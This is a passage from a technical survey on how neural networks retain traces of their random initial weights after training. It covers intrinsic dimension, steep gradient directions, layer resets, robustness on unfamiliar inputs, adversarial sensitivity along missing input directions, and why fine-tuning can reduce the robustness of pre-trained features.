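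This is compatible with the existence of a large bulk. In the digit network, about 500 of the 4,810 directions were chaotic, so a random change would have about a third of its length along them. Training would magnify that part even if it left the rest unchanged. Kwok and colleagues changed the weights at random or along a gradient, and neither method isolates a bulk. They did find evidence against extending the linear picture to whole training runs, because the distance between copies would grow exponentially in a linearised system but did not in their experiments.

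The same changes had much less effect when Kwok and colleagues made them after only 0.5% of training, and pre-trained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. But longer pre-training did not always increase stability. For some tasks, the language model BERT was most sensitive when fine-tuning began from its last pre-training checkpoint.

Whether the initialisation visibly affects the trained network also depends on the training recipe. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) multiplied the random starting weights of a nine-layer image network by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and trained it on CIFAR-10. With plain mini-batch gradient descent at a low learning rate and a batch size of 128, every version reached more than 99.5% training accuracy, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the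 largest. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 barely changed the gap. With Adam at the same learning rate, the gap between the best and worst scales was only 4.3 points. With a well-tuned standard recipe, which combined a higher learning rate with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, the gap was zero.

Das and colleagues relate these results to quantities that accumulate during training. For weight decay, the quantity is γ Σ η, the decay strength times the sum of the learning rates over all steps. This matches the linear calculation, in which a weight that the data don't affect keeps about e^(−γ Σ η) of its starting value. The singular value of a bulk direction would then be this factor instead of 1, so enough weight decay could erase the bulk even where the data don't affect it.

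For mini-batch noise, the quantity is Σ η² divided by the batch size, where η is the learning rate. It grows a hundredfold when the learning rate rises tenfold, but only about seventeenfold when training lasts 5,000 passes instead of 300. That may be why a higher learning rate narrowed the gap and longer training did not. However, these experiments varied only the overall scale of the initial weights and tested only images similar to the training data. A training recipe that removes the effect of scale on test accuracy could still leave traces of the initial weights that affect performance on other kinds of images.

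Small language models keep traces of their random starting weights after training. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that a statistical fingerprint of these weights was still detectable after training on about 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and that it could be used to tell apart models trained from different seeds. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models that differed only in their starting weights or only in the order of their training data. Classifiers learned to tell the models apart, but the models' behaviour converged over checkpoints of up to a trillion tokens. Both results could hold if much of what survives has little effect on familiar text, though neither paper tested whether a large part of the network stays where it started.

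### Intrinsic dimension

In the two-parameter example, several measures of what training leaves unchanged agree. The direction (1, −1) has zero curvature, receives no gradient, has a singular value of 1 and leads from one solution to another. In a deep network, a direction can have some of these properties without the others. Intrinsic dimension, an older measure, depends only on the last property.

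*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) defines intrinsic dimension as the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of solutions. Its example has 1,000 parameters in ten groups of 100, where the first group must add up to 1, the second to 2 and so on. These ten constraints leave a 990-dimensional set of solutions, so the intrinsic dimension is 10.

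For a neural network, Li and colleagues estimated the number by training in a random slice of parameter space:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the random start, P is a fixed random matrix with d columns, and training changes only the d numbers in z, which start at zero. Training can therefore reach only a random d-dimensional slice of parameter space. If the set of solutions is flat and has dimension s, the slice will almost always miss it when d + s is less than the number of parameters, and almost always meet it otherwise. The researchers raised d until the network reached 90% of the accuracy of ordinary training. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with 199,210 parameters needed only about 750 dimensions. Across 20 networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 24, the estimated number of dimensions needed varied by a factor of only 1.33, so nearly every added parameter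 added a dimension to the set of solutions.

This result shows that a network can learn the task fairly well while more than 99% of its dimensions keep their starting values. It doesn't show how many dimensions ordinary training leaves unchanged, or which ones. Restricting the directions in which the weights can move can change which dimension stays fixed. In the two-parameter example, ordinary training from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1) and preserves w₁ − w₂, while training restricted to the direction (2, 1) ends at (1.33, 0.67) and preserves w₁ − 2w₂.

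The estimated dimension also depends on how good a solution has to be. When Li and colleagues required solutions to match the full accuracy of ordinary training, the estimate varied widely and sometimes came close to the total number of parameters. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) adds that the estimate depends on the optimiser as well as the chosen tolerance, so it can differ from the true dimension.

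### Steep directions

In a classifier with k classes, the loss typically curves much more steeply along k directions in parameter space than along the rest. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that, soon after training began, almost all of the gradient lay in the space spanned by these k directions. That space changed little after about the first 100 steps. With ten classes, learning seemed to take place in about ten dimensions and leave the network nearly unchanged along the others.

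In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested this by altering the training steps. When they kept only the part of each step along the k steep directions, the loss stopped falling. When they removed that part and kept the rest, the loss fell as well as in ordinary training. They found this in three kinds of network. Two of them had reached only 53% and 69% training accuracy when the restriction began, so they still had room to improve.

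A loss with two parameters explains how most of the gradient can contribute so little:

L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²)

At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the slope is 10 along x and 0.5 along y, so the gradient points almost entirely along x. But x contributes only 0.05 to the remaining loss, while y contributes 0.125. Ordinary gradient descent would soon bring x to zero and then make steady progress along y. In mini-batch training, the random choice of examples keeps pushing x away from zero, and the steep curvature turns each small displacement into a large gradient. Most of each step corrects this noise. When Song and colleagues switched to computing the gradient from all the examples, it quickly stopped pointing along the steep directions.

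Later experiments had similar results. *BSFA* (2025) reports that rescaling the steps along the steep directions hardly affected training speed, while rescaling those along the other directions affected it strongly. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks trained without any steps along the steep directions often matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary training, but their training often diverged at higher learning rates.

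These papers use "bulk" to mean everything outside the k steep directions, which in the digit network would be 4,800 of the 4,810 dimensions. That would include most of the roughly 3,000 dimensions that training leaves unchanged, but also most of those in which the network learns. This is why training works in the bulk as Song and colleagues define it but fails in the bulk of the training Jacobian.

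Gradient directions are an unreliable guide in language models too. Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, split a single batch of text in two and calculated the 128 leading gradient directions of a weight matrix from each half. In a model with 160 million parameters, an average of only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible across the four matrices tested. The pattern held in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Most of the apparent change in these directions between training steps therefore came from the choice of examples, and a direction missing from the leading set at one step may well appear in it at the next.

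### Resetting whole layers

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained networks normally, then reset one layer at a time to its starting values without retraining. In a network with three hidden layers trained on MNIST, resetting the first layer destroyed the predictions, but resetting any other layer did little harm. Replacing any layer with new random values reduced accuracy to chance. The network therefore hardly depended on how training had changed the later layers, but the rest of the network had adapted to the particular random values those layers started with.

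A layer that tolerates a reset may still have moved during training. The researchers measured how far each layer had moved and found no obvious link between that distance and the damage from a reset. Movement in some directions affects the output much more than movement in others, so distance alone does not determine the damage.

Deeper networks also largely tolerated having a single block of layers reset to its initial values. In a 152-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the error from 8.54% to an average of 8.74%, excluding the first block of each stage. In a 50-layer network trained on the harder ImageNet task, the same change raised the error from 34.74% to 38.54%. Blocks in these networks also tolerated fresh random values, probably because each has a connection that carries its input past the block unchanged. Resetting all the tolerant layers together gave poor results, but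 the 152-layer network tolerated resetting about half its layers when the researchers chose them carefully.

Adding up the results for single layers therefore doesn't give the share of a network that training leaves unused. The results also concern familiar test images, and a reset that barely hurts performance on those images could still change predictions on unfamiliar inputs, just as moving the weights along the bulk does.

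### Input directions that the architecture favours

Training can also leave a network's response to an input direction nearly unchanged when learning the task requires it to change. In *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) tested networks on two classes that form concentric circles in a plane within a high-dimensional input space, with only noise in the other dimensions. A sufficiently wide fully connected network could learn the boundary however the plane was oriented. ResNet-18, a much larger image network, learned it when its architecture made it sensitive to both directions of the plane. When it was sensitive to only one, it fitted the training data using noise and failed on new examples.

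The researchers describe this sensitivity with a matrix G. To calculate it, they take the slope of the output with respect to each input coordinate, multiply these slopes in pairs, and average the products over random starting weights and random inputs. The untrained architecture typically responds strongly to input directions with large eigenvalues of G. For a simple linear convolutional network, they prove that as width grows, the initial change in sensitivity becomes proportional to GSG, where S describes how the training inputs vary.

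Suppose the inputs vary equally along two directions, and G is 1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. GSG is then 1 for the first and 0.0001 for the second, so the weaker sensitivity changes 10,000 times more slowly. The geometric invariance hypothesis extends this idea to other architectures and to all of training. Under this hypothesis, a network's sensitivity hardly changes along input directions to which its architecture makes it only weakly sensitive at the start.

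To test this, Movahedi and colleagues relabelled CIFAR-10 images according to their component along one chosen direction. Three types of image network reached 100% training accuracy, but their test accuracy fell as the direction became less favoured. The training inputs varied along the chosen direction and that variation determined the labels, whereas training inputs do not vary within the frozen subspace of a linear model. The structure that persists is also a property of the architecture rather than of one random initialisation, since G is an average over many initialisations. The hypothesis remains a conjecture for these networks. The researchers also removed the normalisation layers from two of the three for the image experiments, so the effect may differ in the standard versions.

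## What do leftover random weights do on unfamiliar inputs?

In MNIST, the corner pixels of every training image are black. The first-layer weights attached to these pixels are multiplied by zero throughout training, so plain gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. These weights have no effect until a test image has noise or brightness in its corners. They then add a random amount, unrelated to the digit, to each hidden unit's input.

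Suppose 100 of these pixels rise from 0 to 1, and their weights have mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The input to each hidden unit then changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. Doubling the starting weights would double this change.

### The same weights in a Bayesian network

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) studied an extreme case of this problem. A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before training. Training updates the prior to a posterior, which favours weights that fit the training data. The network then averages its predictions over many weight settings drawn from the posterior. The usual alternative keeps only the most probable setting, known as the MAP solution. With a Gaussian prior centred on zero, finding the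 MAP solution amounts to ordinary training with weight decay.

Let w be a weight on a pixel that is zero in every training image, and suppose the prior treats w as independent of all the other weights, W_rest. Izmailov and colleagues prove that

p(W_rest, w | data) = p(W_rest | data) · p(w)

The posterior is proportional to the prior times the probability of the data given the weights. That probability doesn't depend on w, so the posterior of w is the same as its prior. Each draw from the posterior gives w a random value, while the MAP solution sets it to zero, the prior's peak.

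The random values cancel in the average in a linear model if the prior has mean zero, but they generally don't in a ReLU network. Suppose a ReLU unit receives 1 from the rest of the image, and its weight on a black pixel is +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the pixel rises to 3, the unit outputs 4 in one case and 0 in the other. The average is 2, although the correct value is still 1.

On clean MNIST digits, a fully connected Bayesian network and its MAP counterpart were almost equally accurate, at 98.2% and 98.5%. With Gaussian noise added, the Bayesian network fell to 43.2% and the MAP solution to 70.6%. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the Bayesian network was over 5 points more accurate than the MAP solution on ordinary test images, but at the strongest level of pixelation it reached only 44%, against 69% for MAP.

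These networks have other weaknesses besides leftover weights. The MAP solution for MNIST has near-zero weights on black pixels, but its accuracy still fell to 50.6% on brightened digits and 34.1% on digits with stripes. The Bayesian network did much worse on the brightened digits, at 22.3%, and about the same on the stripes, at 34.8%.

In an ordinary network, the harm from leftover random weights depends on the scale of the initial weights. Izmailov and colleagues trained fully connected networks without weight decay, drawing the initial weights uniformly between −b and b, for values of b from 0.001 to 1. Networks with smaller b were more accurate on most MNIST corruptions. At the usual scale, removing weight decay did little overall harm because the initial weights were already close to zero.

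### Why any linear dependency has the same effect

Photographs like those in CIFAR-10 rarely have a pixel that is black in every image. But a pixel can vary and still leave weights unconstrained if its value follows from the values of other pixels. Suppose two pixels, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training images. Their contribution to a hidden unit is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = ½(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)

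The last term is zero in training, so w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value, as in the two-parameter example. That value affects the network's output on a test image in which the two pixels differ.

Part of the random initialisation also persists when a pixel is constant but not zero. If preprocessing turns black into −0.4, the weight w on a pixel that is black in every training image receives a gradient, but that gradient is always −0.4 times the gradient of the unit's bias b, the constant the unit adds to its input. As a result, w + 0.4b keeps its initial value throughout training.

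Izmailov and colleagues prove the general version for independent Gaussian priors of equal variance. If every training input satisfies c₁x₁ + … + c_m x_m = c₀, then in each first-layer unit the posterior of c₁w₁ + … + c_m w_m − c₀b equals its prior, and the MAP solution sets this combination to zero. A convolutional network applies the same small filter across the whole image, so for the same result the dependency has to hold within every patch the filter covers. Black corners alone are usually harmless in such a network, because the same filter weights also process the centre of the image.

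To test this explanation, the researchers added noise to MNIST digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least, and separately along the 50 in which they varied most. The MAP solution was very robust to noise along the low-variance directions, but the Bayesian network was not. The two were similarly robust along the high-variance directions. The researchers also replaced the prior with one that has little variance in directions where the data vary little. In a convolutional Bayesian network, this raised accuracy on noisy digits from 32.7% to 58.3%. These tests support the explanation more directly for noise than for pixelation. The new prior also helped little on brightened or foggy digits, which the paper attributes to a different cause. Adding a constant to every pixel shifts a filter's output by that constant times the sum of the filter's weights.

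### How small a change can flip the label?

Random noise isn't the worst case, because an attacker can choose a change that the leftover weights amplify. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated how much damage this can do in the network

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x)

The network N has m hidden units and d input coordinates, and the sign of N(x) is the predicted label. The training inputs lie in a subspace with d − ℓ dimensions, so ℓ input directions are missing from the training data. The theorems make no other assumption about the number or arrangement of the training examples. Each hidden unit i has a vector of input weights wᵢ, whose entries start as Gaussian values with variance 1/d, and an output weight uᵢ, which is randomly set to +1/√m or −1/√m. Gradient descent on logistic loss trains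 the wᵢ, while the uᵢ stay fixed.

Take an input x₀ in the subspace that activates k of the hidden units. The slope of the output along the missing directions is the sum of uᵢŵᵢ over these units, where ŵᵢ is the part of wᵢ in the missing directions. Every ŵᵢ still has its random starting value. Each coordinate of the sum therefore adds up k random terms of variance 1/(md), and there are ℓ coordinates, so the squared length of the slope is about kℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues prove that the length is at least

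√(kℓ / (2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). If half the units are active and half the directions are missing, the slope is at least 0.35. More training data from the same subspace would not lower this bound unless they also changed the number of active units.

A steep slope alone doesn't prove that a small change flips the label, because hidden units can switch on or off along the way. A second theorem therefore constructs the change explicitly. To flip a positive prediction, add the leftover parts ŵᵢ of all units with negative output weights, and subtract those of all units with positive ones. Moving the input in this direction strengthens the negative units and doesn't strengthen the positive ones, because each random vector overlaps strongly with itself and only weakly with the others. The opposite direction flips a negative prediction. Apart from its sign and length, the same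 perturbation works for every input in the subspace, and its length is at most

8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active units whose output weights oppose the current prediction. If k′ is a quarter of m and ℓ is half of d, this comes to 64 times the size of the output. An input whose entries are around 1 has a length of √d, so in high dimensions the perturbation can be small by comparison.

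The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), so the input must have many more dimensions than the network has hidden units. With 100 hidden units and half the directions missing, the input needs more than 130,000 coordinates. Such an input typically has a length of about 366, so for an output of 1 the guaranteed perturbation is roughly a sixth as long as the input. Melamed and colleagues consider this requirement a limitation of their proof technique.

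Smaller starting weights reduce the slope in proportion. If their standard deviation is β, the slope is at most β√(2kℓ/m) with high probability. An L2 penalty, equivalent here to weight decay, shrinks the leftover parts at every step, just as it does in a linear model. Melamed and colleagues projected MNIST images onto 32 dimensions and trained a three-layer network on them with progressively smaller initial weights in the first layer. As the initial weights shrank, attacks along the missing directions needed larger perturbations to succeed, while attacks within the 32 dimensions hardly changed.

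Ordinary images satisfy the subspace assumption only approximately. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 directions account for 95% of the variance, but the data also varies along many of the others, so weights in those directions receive some gradient. Real data may also lie near a curved surface. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional, but its points span both directions of the plane, so neither direction is missing from the data. Melamed and colleagues leave open which curved surfaces allow a similar result.

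Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, report related results for graph neural networks, which process items and the links between them. They derive an upper limit on how far an attack can change the output, and this limit rises with the size of the starting weights. In its simplest form, the limit also roughly doubles per layer with every pass through the data, so it is too loose to show that the actual risk rises in the same way. Their experiments are stronger evidence, in which robustness differed by up to 50% between initialisation methods.

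### Cancelling the random initial function

The random function f₀ that a wide network computes before training also leaves some error on inputs outside the training set. Zhang and colleagues remove this error with antisymmetrical initialisation. They make two copies of the network, with parameters θ and θ′, and train the combination

f_ASI(x) = (f(x, θ) − f(x, θ′)) / √2

Both copies start from the same random values, so the initial output is zero on every input. The minus sign gives the copies opposite gradients, so they don't stay identical. The factor 1/√2 keeps the kernel unchanged because each copy contributes half of the original kernel. An earlier method duplicated only the last hidden layer and gave the copies opposite output weights. This also makes the initial output zero, but it removes the earlier layers' contribution to the kernel and doubles that of the last two layers.

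Zhang and colleagues first tested antisymmetrical initialisation on ten points from the curve sin(4x), using a wide network whose starting weights were ten times their usual scale. The ordinary network's curve passed through the points but fluctuated between them, while the antisymmetrical network's curve was flatter. On Boston house prices, with 400 training examples, 106 test examples and starting weights at five times the usual scale, the antisymmetrical network had a much smaller test error. The theory also predicted the ordinary network's individual test outputs well.

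They then used Adam to train a classifier with several hidden layers of 400 units on MNIST. This network did not meet the theory's conditions, but antisymmetrical initialisation still brought its training and test accuracy above 90% after a single pass through the data. The advantage was largest early in training, because ordinary training also shrinks the error from f₀. The two regression experiments used unusually large starting weights, so antisymmetrical initialisation would probably have helped less there with weights of standard size.

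Leftover random weights can affect a trained network's output on unfamiliar inputs even if the network's initial output is zero everywhere. Suppose the network subtracts the outputs of two identical copies, so they cancel before training. Each copy has one ReLU unit with weights (1, 0.8), the second input is always zero in training, and only the heads are trained. Training the network to output 1 on (1, 0) makes the two heads differ by 1. On (1, 1), the unit's value is 1.8 instead of 1 because of the leftover weight of 0.8, so the trained network outputs 1.8.

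Antisymmetrical initialisation can also remove useful predictions, because it would cancel whatever a complete pre-trained network had learned to predict. Zhang and colleagues note that starting from a function learned on related tasks could reduce the error, and they recommend a zero initial output when no such function is available.

### High frequencies at the start

In the sin(4x) experiment, the part of f₀ that survived consisted mainly of rapid fluctuations. *How much does Initialization Affect Generalization?* (Ramasinghe, Macdonald and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result. A network's function on a bounded region of inputs can be written as a combination of waves of different frequencies. Under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, for any positive rate ε, there is a frequency above which every wave changes more slowly than ε. This holds for essentially all standard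 architectures, but the theorem doesn't give a value for that frequency.

In one experiment, they pre-trained a ReLU network on sin(10πx), then trained it on points from sin(πx) spaced one unit apart. The network learned the slow wave but kept the fast one, so its output fitted the training points but oscillated between them. The fast wave completes exactly five cycles between neighbouring points, so it has the same value at each of them. Fitting the points therefore required almost no change to the fast wave, even apart from the slow learning of high frequencies. When the same kind of network started from a standard random initialisation, with little energy at high frequencies, it learned only the slow wave.

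The activation function matters mostly because it affects which frequencies the network starts with. Networks with Gaussian activations instead of ReLUs started with more high frequencies and interpolated poorly, but they produced smooth curves when given starting weights without those frequencies.

Ramasinghe and colleagues pre-trained nine kinds of image classifier on randomly shuffled labels to try to introduce high frequencies, then trained them on the correct labels until each reached 100% training accuracy. Test accuracy was lower than after a random start in every case. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 86.7% to 80.9% for DenseNet, from 82.4% to 69.0% for ResNet-18 and from 86.7% to 49.3% for ConvMixer.

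Learning wrong labels first might have been enough to cause the drop, so the researchers also pre-trained two of the networks on swapped labels that stayed fixed. ResNet-18 then reached 82.9% test accuracy and ConvMixer 85.3%, close to their results from random initialisation. If the researchers swapped whole classes, as their description suggests, a network could learn those labels without memorising each image. They acknowledge that pre-training on random labels may have had harmful effects other than adding high frequencies. The test images came from the same distribution as the training images, so the experiment shows that harm from a bad initialisation can persist through training, but not how that initialisation affects accuracy under a distribution shift.

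### Drift towards a constant prediction

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less familiar, predictions often moved towards a single value, close to what they call the optimal constant solution. This is the output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier, it is the proportion of each class in the training data, so with ten equally common classes it gives each a probability of 10%. If leftover randomness dominated on unfamiliar inputs, predictions should instead become more erratic as inputs moved away from the training data.

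Kang and colleagues measured this on eight datasets that included photographs, skin images and product reviews. To estimate how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small separate model to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily that model could tell the two apart, the closer the main network's predictions tended to be to the optimal constant. The trend held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers. Some networks predicted both a mean and a variance. Their predicted variance rose on unfamiliar inputs, so the effect is not simply that all outputs shrink towards zero.

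The proposed mechanism depends on how training changes the later layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming features φ by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the features of training images lay largely in the few directions for which W produces large outputs. The features of rotated or noisy images lay less in those directions, so Wφ became smaller, and this shrinkage built up across layers. The biases then determined most of the output. Setting the features at a late layer to zero left an output close to the optimal constant.

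Their theory supports this mechanism in the simplified case of deep ReLU networks without biases in the hidden layers. If such a network is sufficiently deep and wide, gradient descent with infinitely small steps drives its weights towards matrices that respond to almost only one direction. An input whose features miss that direction at any layer gets a small output. The result describes the direction the weights themselves converge to as they grow without limit. Soudry and colleagues found in measurements that this growth can be slow, so a network whose training stops earlier may keep a noticeable random part in its weights.

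A constant prediction is less confident but no more accurate, since with ten equally common classes it is right only 10% of the time. It can still be useful when the constant corresponds to a safe action. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. On CIFAR-10, the best constant prediction is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining, so a network abstains more often as its predictions drift towards these values. In the experiments, these networks abstained more often and earned more reward on shifted data than standard classifiers, which almost never abstained.

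### When should each account apply?

Sensitivity to attack and drift towards a constant can occur in the same network. Suppose the output has a slope g along the ℓ missing directions. A small change of length r in the steepest direction alters the output by rg, while a random change of the same length across the missing directions typically alters it by about rg/√ℓ. With 400 missing directions, the change in the steepest direction has about 20 times the effect. Noise and natural shifts are unlikely to line up with that direction, but an attacker can look for it. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that outputs can fail to drift towards a constant on adversarial inputs.

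On non-adversarial shifts, leftover weights should do the most damage when they started large, training used little or no weight decay, and the shift changes inputs strongly along directions missing from the training data, as noise in the black corners of a digit image does. Rotating, shearing or moving the digit is more likely to preserve the linear dependencies between pixels, and Bayesian networks with random leftover weights were at their most competitive on those changes. When the starting weights are small or weight decay has shrunk them, and the later layers respond to only a few directions, the network's output is more likely to drift towards the constant.

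A random initial function or high initial frequencies can cause errors even on familiar kinds of input, in the gaps between training examples. More examples of the same kind should therefore reduce these errors. But training on more digits with black corners, however many, won't constrain the weights on the corner pixels.

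## Why can fine-tuning make a good pre-trained model less robust?

Kumar and colleagues attribute the loss of robustness to feature distortion, in which fine-tuning changes the features of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones, so the same head no longer works well for both. They proved that this happens in two-layer linear networks and tested the theory's predictions on image classifiers.

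### A network with one feature

Suppose a network with two inputs and one feature computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the feature weights and v is the head. The true weights are (2, 2), and pre-training has produced the feature weights (1, 1). These features are perfect, because a head of 2 gives the right answer for every input. The new head starts at 0, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with target 2.

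Linear probing keeps the feature weights at (1, 1) and trains the head until it reaches 2. The network's overall weights are then (2, 2), so its output is also correct for (0, 1), an input unlike anything in training.

Fine-tuning trains the feature weights as well. The output on the training example is vb₁, which doesn't depend on b₂, so b₂ receives no gradient and stays at 1. Let r = vb₁ − 2 be the error. With squared loss and infinitely small steps, v changes at the rate −2rb₁ and b₁ at the rate −2rv. Therefore v² and b₁² both change at the rate −4rvb₁, and v² − b₁² stays at its initial value of 0 − 1 = −1. Training ends when vb₁ = 2. Solving this together with v² − b₁² = −1 gives b₁ ≈ 1.60 and v ≈ 1.25.

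| | b₁ | b₂ | Head | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear probing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.60 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |

The correct output is 2 in both columns. Fine-tuning gets the training example right partly by raising b₁, so the head doesn't reach the value required to output 2 on (0, 1).

In a one-layer model, keeping a good starting value outside the training subspace always helps, because no other weight affects the prediction there. In this network, b₂ also keeps its good starting value, but the prediction on (0, 1) is b₂ multiplied by the head, which fine-tuning has changed. Pre-training had set the two feature weights in the correct ratio. Fine-tuning changes b₁ but not b₂, so the ratio b₂/b₁ falls from 1 to 0.62.

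Stopping fine-tuning early makes the error on (0, 1) larger. The correct output is 2, but the network's output equals v, which rises only from 0 to 1.25 during training. The network would be correct on both inputs only if v = 2 and b₁ = 1, which gives v² − b₁² = 3. Fine-tuning keeps v² − b₁² at −1, so it never reaches those values.

### The general theorem

With k features and d input coordinates, the network computes f(x) = vᵀBx. Each row of the k-by-d matrix B produces one feature, and v holds the k weights of the head. The gradient of the squared loss with respect to B is

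∇_B L = 2 Σᵢ (vᵀBxᵢ − yᵢ) v xᵢᵀ

Multiplying this by an input u orthogonal to every training input gives zero, because each term contains xᵢᵀu = 0. The features Bu therefore keep their pre-trained values throughout fine-tuning, but the output vᵀBu still changes because v does. The conserved quantity generalises to the matrix vvᵀ − BBᵀ.

The theorem of Kumar and colleagues makes these assumptions:

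- The training inputs span m dimensions, where m is less than d − k. As an illustration, they suggest 10,000 input coordinates, 100 features and training inputs that span 5,000 dimensions.
- The pre-trained features B₀ lie within a distance ε of ideal features B*, apart from a possible rotation. The rows of both matrices have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.
- Every combination of the pre-trained features responds to some input direction outside the training subspace. A number c between 0 and 1 measures the weakest such response.
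- The OOD inputs vary in every direction.
- Training uses squared loss and infinitely small steps.

At every moment of fine-tuning, the average squared error L_ood on OOD inputs then satisfies

√L_ood ≥ √σ · [ (c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ]

Here w* is the vector of true weights, and σ is the mean squared size of the OOD inputs along the direction in which they vary least. The quantity φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²| measures how badly the starting head v₀ matches the ideal head v*.

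The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that at some moment the fine-tuned network is accurate on all inputs. Outside the training subspace its features are still the pre-trained ones, so its head v must be close to v*. Multiplying the conserved matrix by v* on both sides gives

(v₀·v*)² − ‖B₀ᵀv*‖² = (v·v*)² − ‖Bᵀv*‖²

B₀ᵀv* is close to the true weights because the pre-trained features are good, and Bᵀv* is close to them if we assume the fine-tuned network is accurate on all inputs. Their squared lengths then nearly cancel, which leaves (v₀·v*)² ≈ (v*·v*)². A random or zero head is very unlikely to satisfy this, so the network almost certainly isn't accurate on all inputs.

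The bound roughly indicates the size of the error, but it is loose. Applying it to the one-feature example requires rescaling the feature weights to length 1 and adding a third input that has no effect on the answer. If the OOD inputs vary equally in all directions, with a mean square of 1, the bound gives an error of at least 0.39, while the actual error is 1.06. The bound can also miss an error completely. With the original feature weights, a starting head of −2 makes φ zero, yet the fine-tuned model outputs −2 on (0, 1).

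Because of the −ε term, the theorem guarantees harm only when the pre-trained features are good. If they are poor, the errors from pre-training and fine-tuning could cancel out, though Kumar and colleagues consider this unlikely.

### Linear probing, then fine-tuning

If the starting head causes the problem, a better starting head should reduce it. In the one-feature example, a head that starts at 1 ends at 1.41 instead of 1.25. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) gets a better starting head by training the head alone before training all the parameters. In the example, probing brings the head to 2 and the training error to zero. Every gradient has that error as a factor, so fine-tuning then changes nothing and the network stays correct on every input.

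Kumar and colleagues prove the same for any number of perfect features, but linear probing alone would be enough in that case. LP-FT is more useful when the features are slightly wrong. Suppose each input has three coordinates, the true weights are (2, 2.4, 2.2), and pre-training has produced one feature with weights (1, 1, 1). The training inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

| Method | Output on (1, 0, 0) | Output on (0, 1, 0) | Output on (0, 0, 1) |
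|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Linear probing | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuning from a zero head | 2 | 2.4 | 1.51 |
| LP-FT | 2 | 2.4 | 2.20 |

Linear probing can't fit both training examples because it has to use the same head for both. Fine-tuning fits them exactly but gets the third input wrong. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning (LP-FT) starts with a head of 2.2, needs only small corrections to the first two feature weights, and barely changes the head.

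Kumar and colleagues prove the pattern in the first three rows more generally. As the pre-trained features approach the ideal ones, linear probing's OOD error becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. When the features have some error, fine-tuning is almost always more accurate ID. They have no proof for LP-FT with imperfect features because they could not derive an upper bound on its OOD error.

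### Results on ten distribution shifts

In 2022, Kumar and colleagues compared the three methods on ten OOD test sets. They started from image networks with good features, including versions of CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, and MoCo-v2, which learned from unlabelled photographs. They chose learning rates and stopping points using ID data only. These were the average accuracies:

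| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

LP-FT scored about 1 point higher than fine-tuning ID and 10 points higher OOD. Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD sets. The largest difference was on DomainNet, where the networks trained on sketches and were tested on photographs, paintings and clip art. Linear probing reached 79.7% there and fine-tuning 55.5%. Without DomainNet, linear probing's average OOD advantage falls from about 7 points to 5.

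Fine-tuning lost some of the robustness that pre-training had provided, but it was still far better than no pre-training. The Living-17 dataset tests, for example, whether a classifier trained on some kinds of bear recognises other kinds. OOD accuracy on it was 58.2% for a network trained from scratch, 77.8% with fine-tuning and 82.2% with linear probing.

LP-FT also had higher effective robustness than fine-tuning. At the same ID accuracy of 97.2% on CIFAR-10, LP-FT reached 90.2% on STL and fine-tuning reached 81.8%. However, LP-FT did not always beat linear probing OOD, and remained about 1.5 points behind it with two CLIP networks on Living-17.

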